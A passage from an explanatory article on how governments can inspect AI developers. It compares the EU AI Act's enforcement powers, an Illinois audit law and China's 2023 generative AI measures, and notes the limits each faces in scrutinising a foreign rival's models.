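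The incident channel has no public deadline for reporting incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that the two governments haven't said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

### When the law lets inspectors in

A company can't drop a legal duty the way Anthropic dropped a voluntary promise. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models. The Commission can demand documents, and can test a model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order the company to withdraw a model from the European market.

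The Commission has these powers over American and Chinese companies that offer their models in the EU. It could therefore examine models from both countries, while neither Washington nor Beijing has the legal authority to examine models from the other's companies. But it has to keep trade secrets confidential, so a company wouldn't learn its rival's results. The Act also doesn't cover AI built solely for military use, and the Commission would have much less to inspect if a developer didn't offer its best model in the EU.

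Illinois has a law on audits of AI developers. Unlike the White House accord, such a law can keep outside scrutiny in place even if a company's managers change their minds. But a US state can't send auditors into a data centre in China, and an American audit would reassure Beijing only if Beijing trusted the auditor.

China's rules give its own regulators similar access to Chinese companies. Under interim measures on generative AI that took effect in 2023, officials can inspect providers, who must explain where their training data came from, how much they used and how their algorithms work. China also publishes a safety framework that discusses the loss of human control over AI, but it is voluntary guidance.

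The 2023 measures apply only to models that their developers offer to the public in China, so they leave out the unreleased models that a foreign rival would most want to know about. Even where they apply, the officials who inspect a company must keep its information confidential, and they work for one of the two governments in the race.
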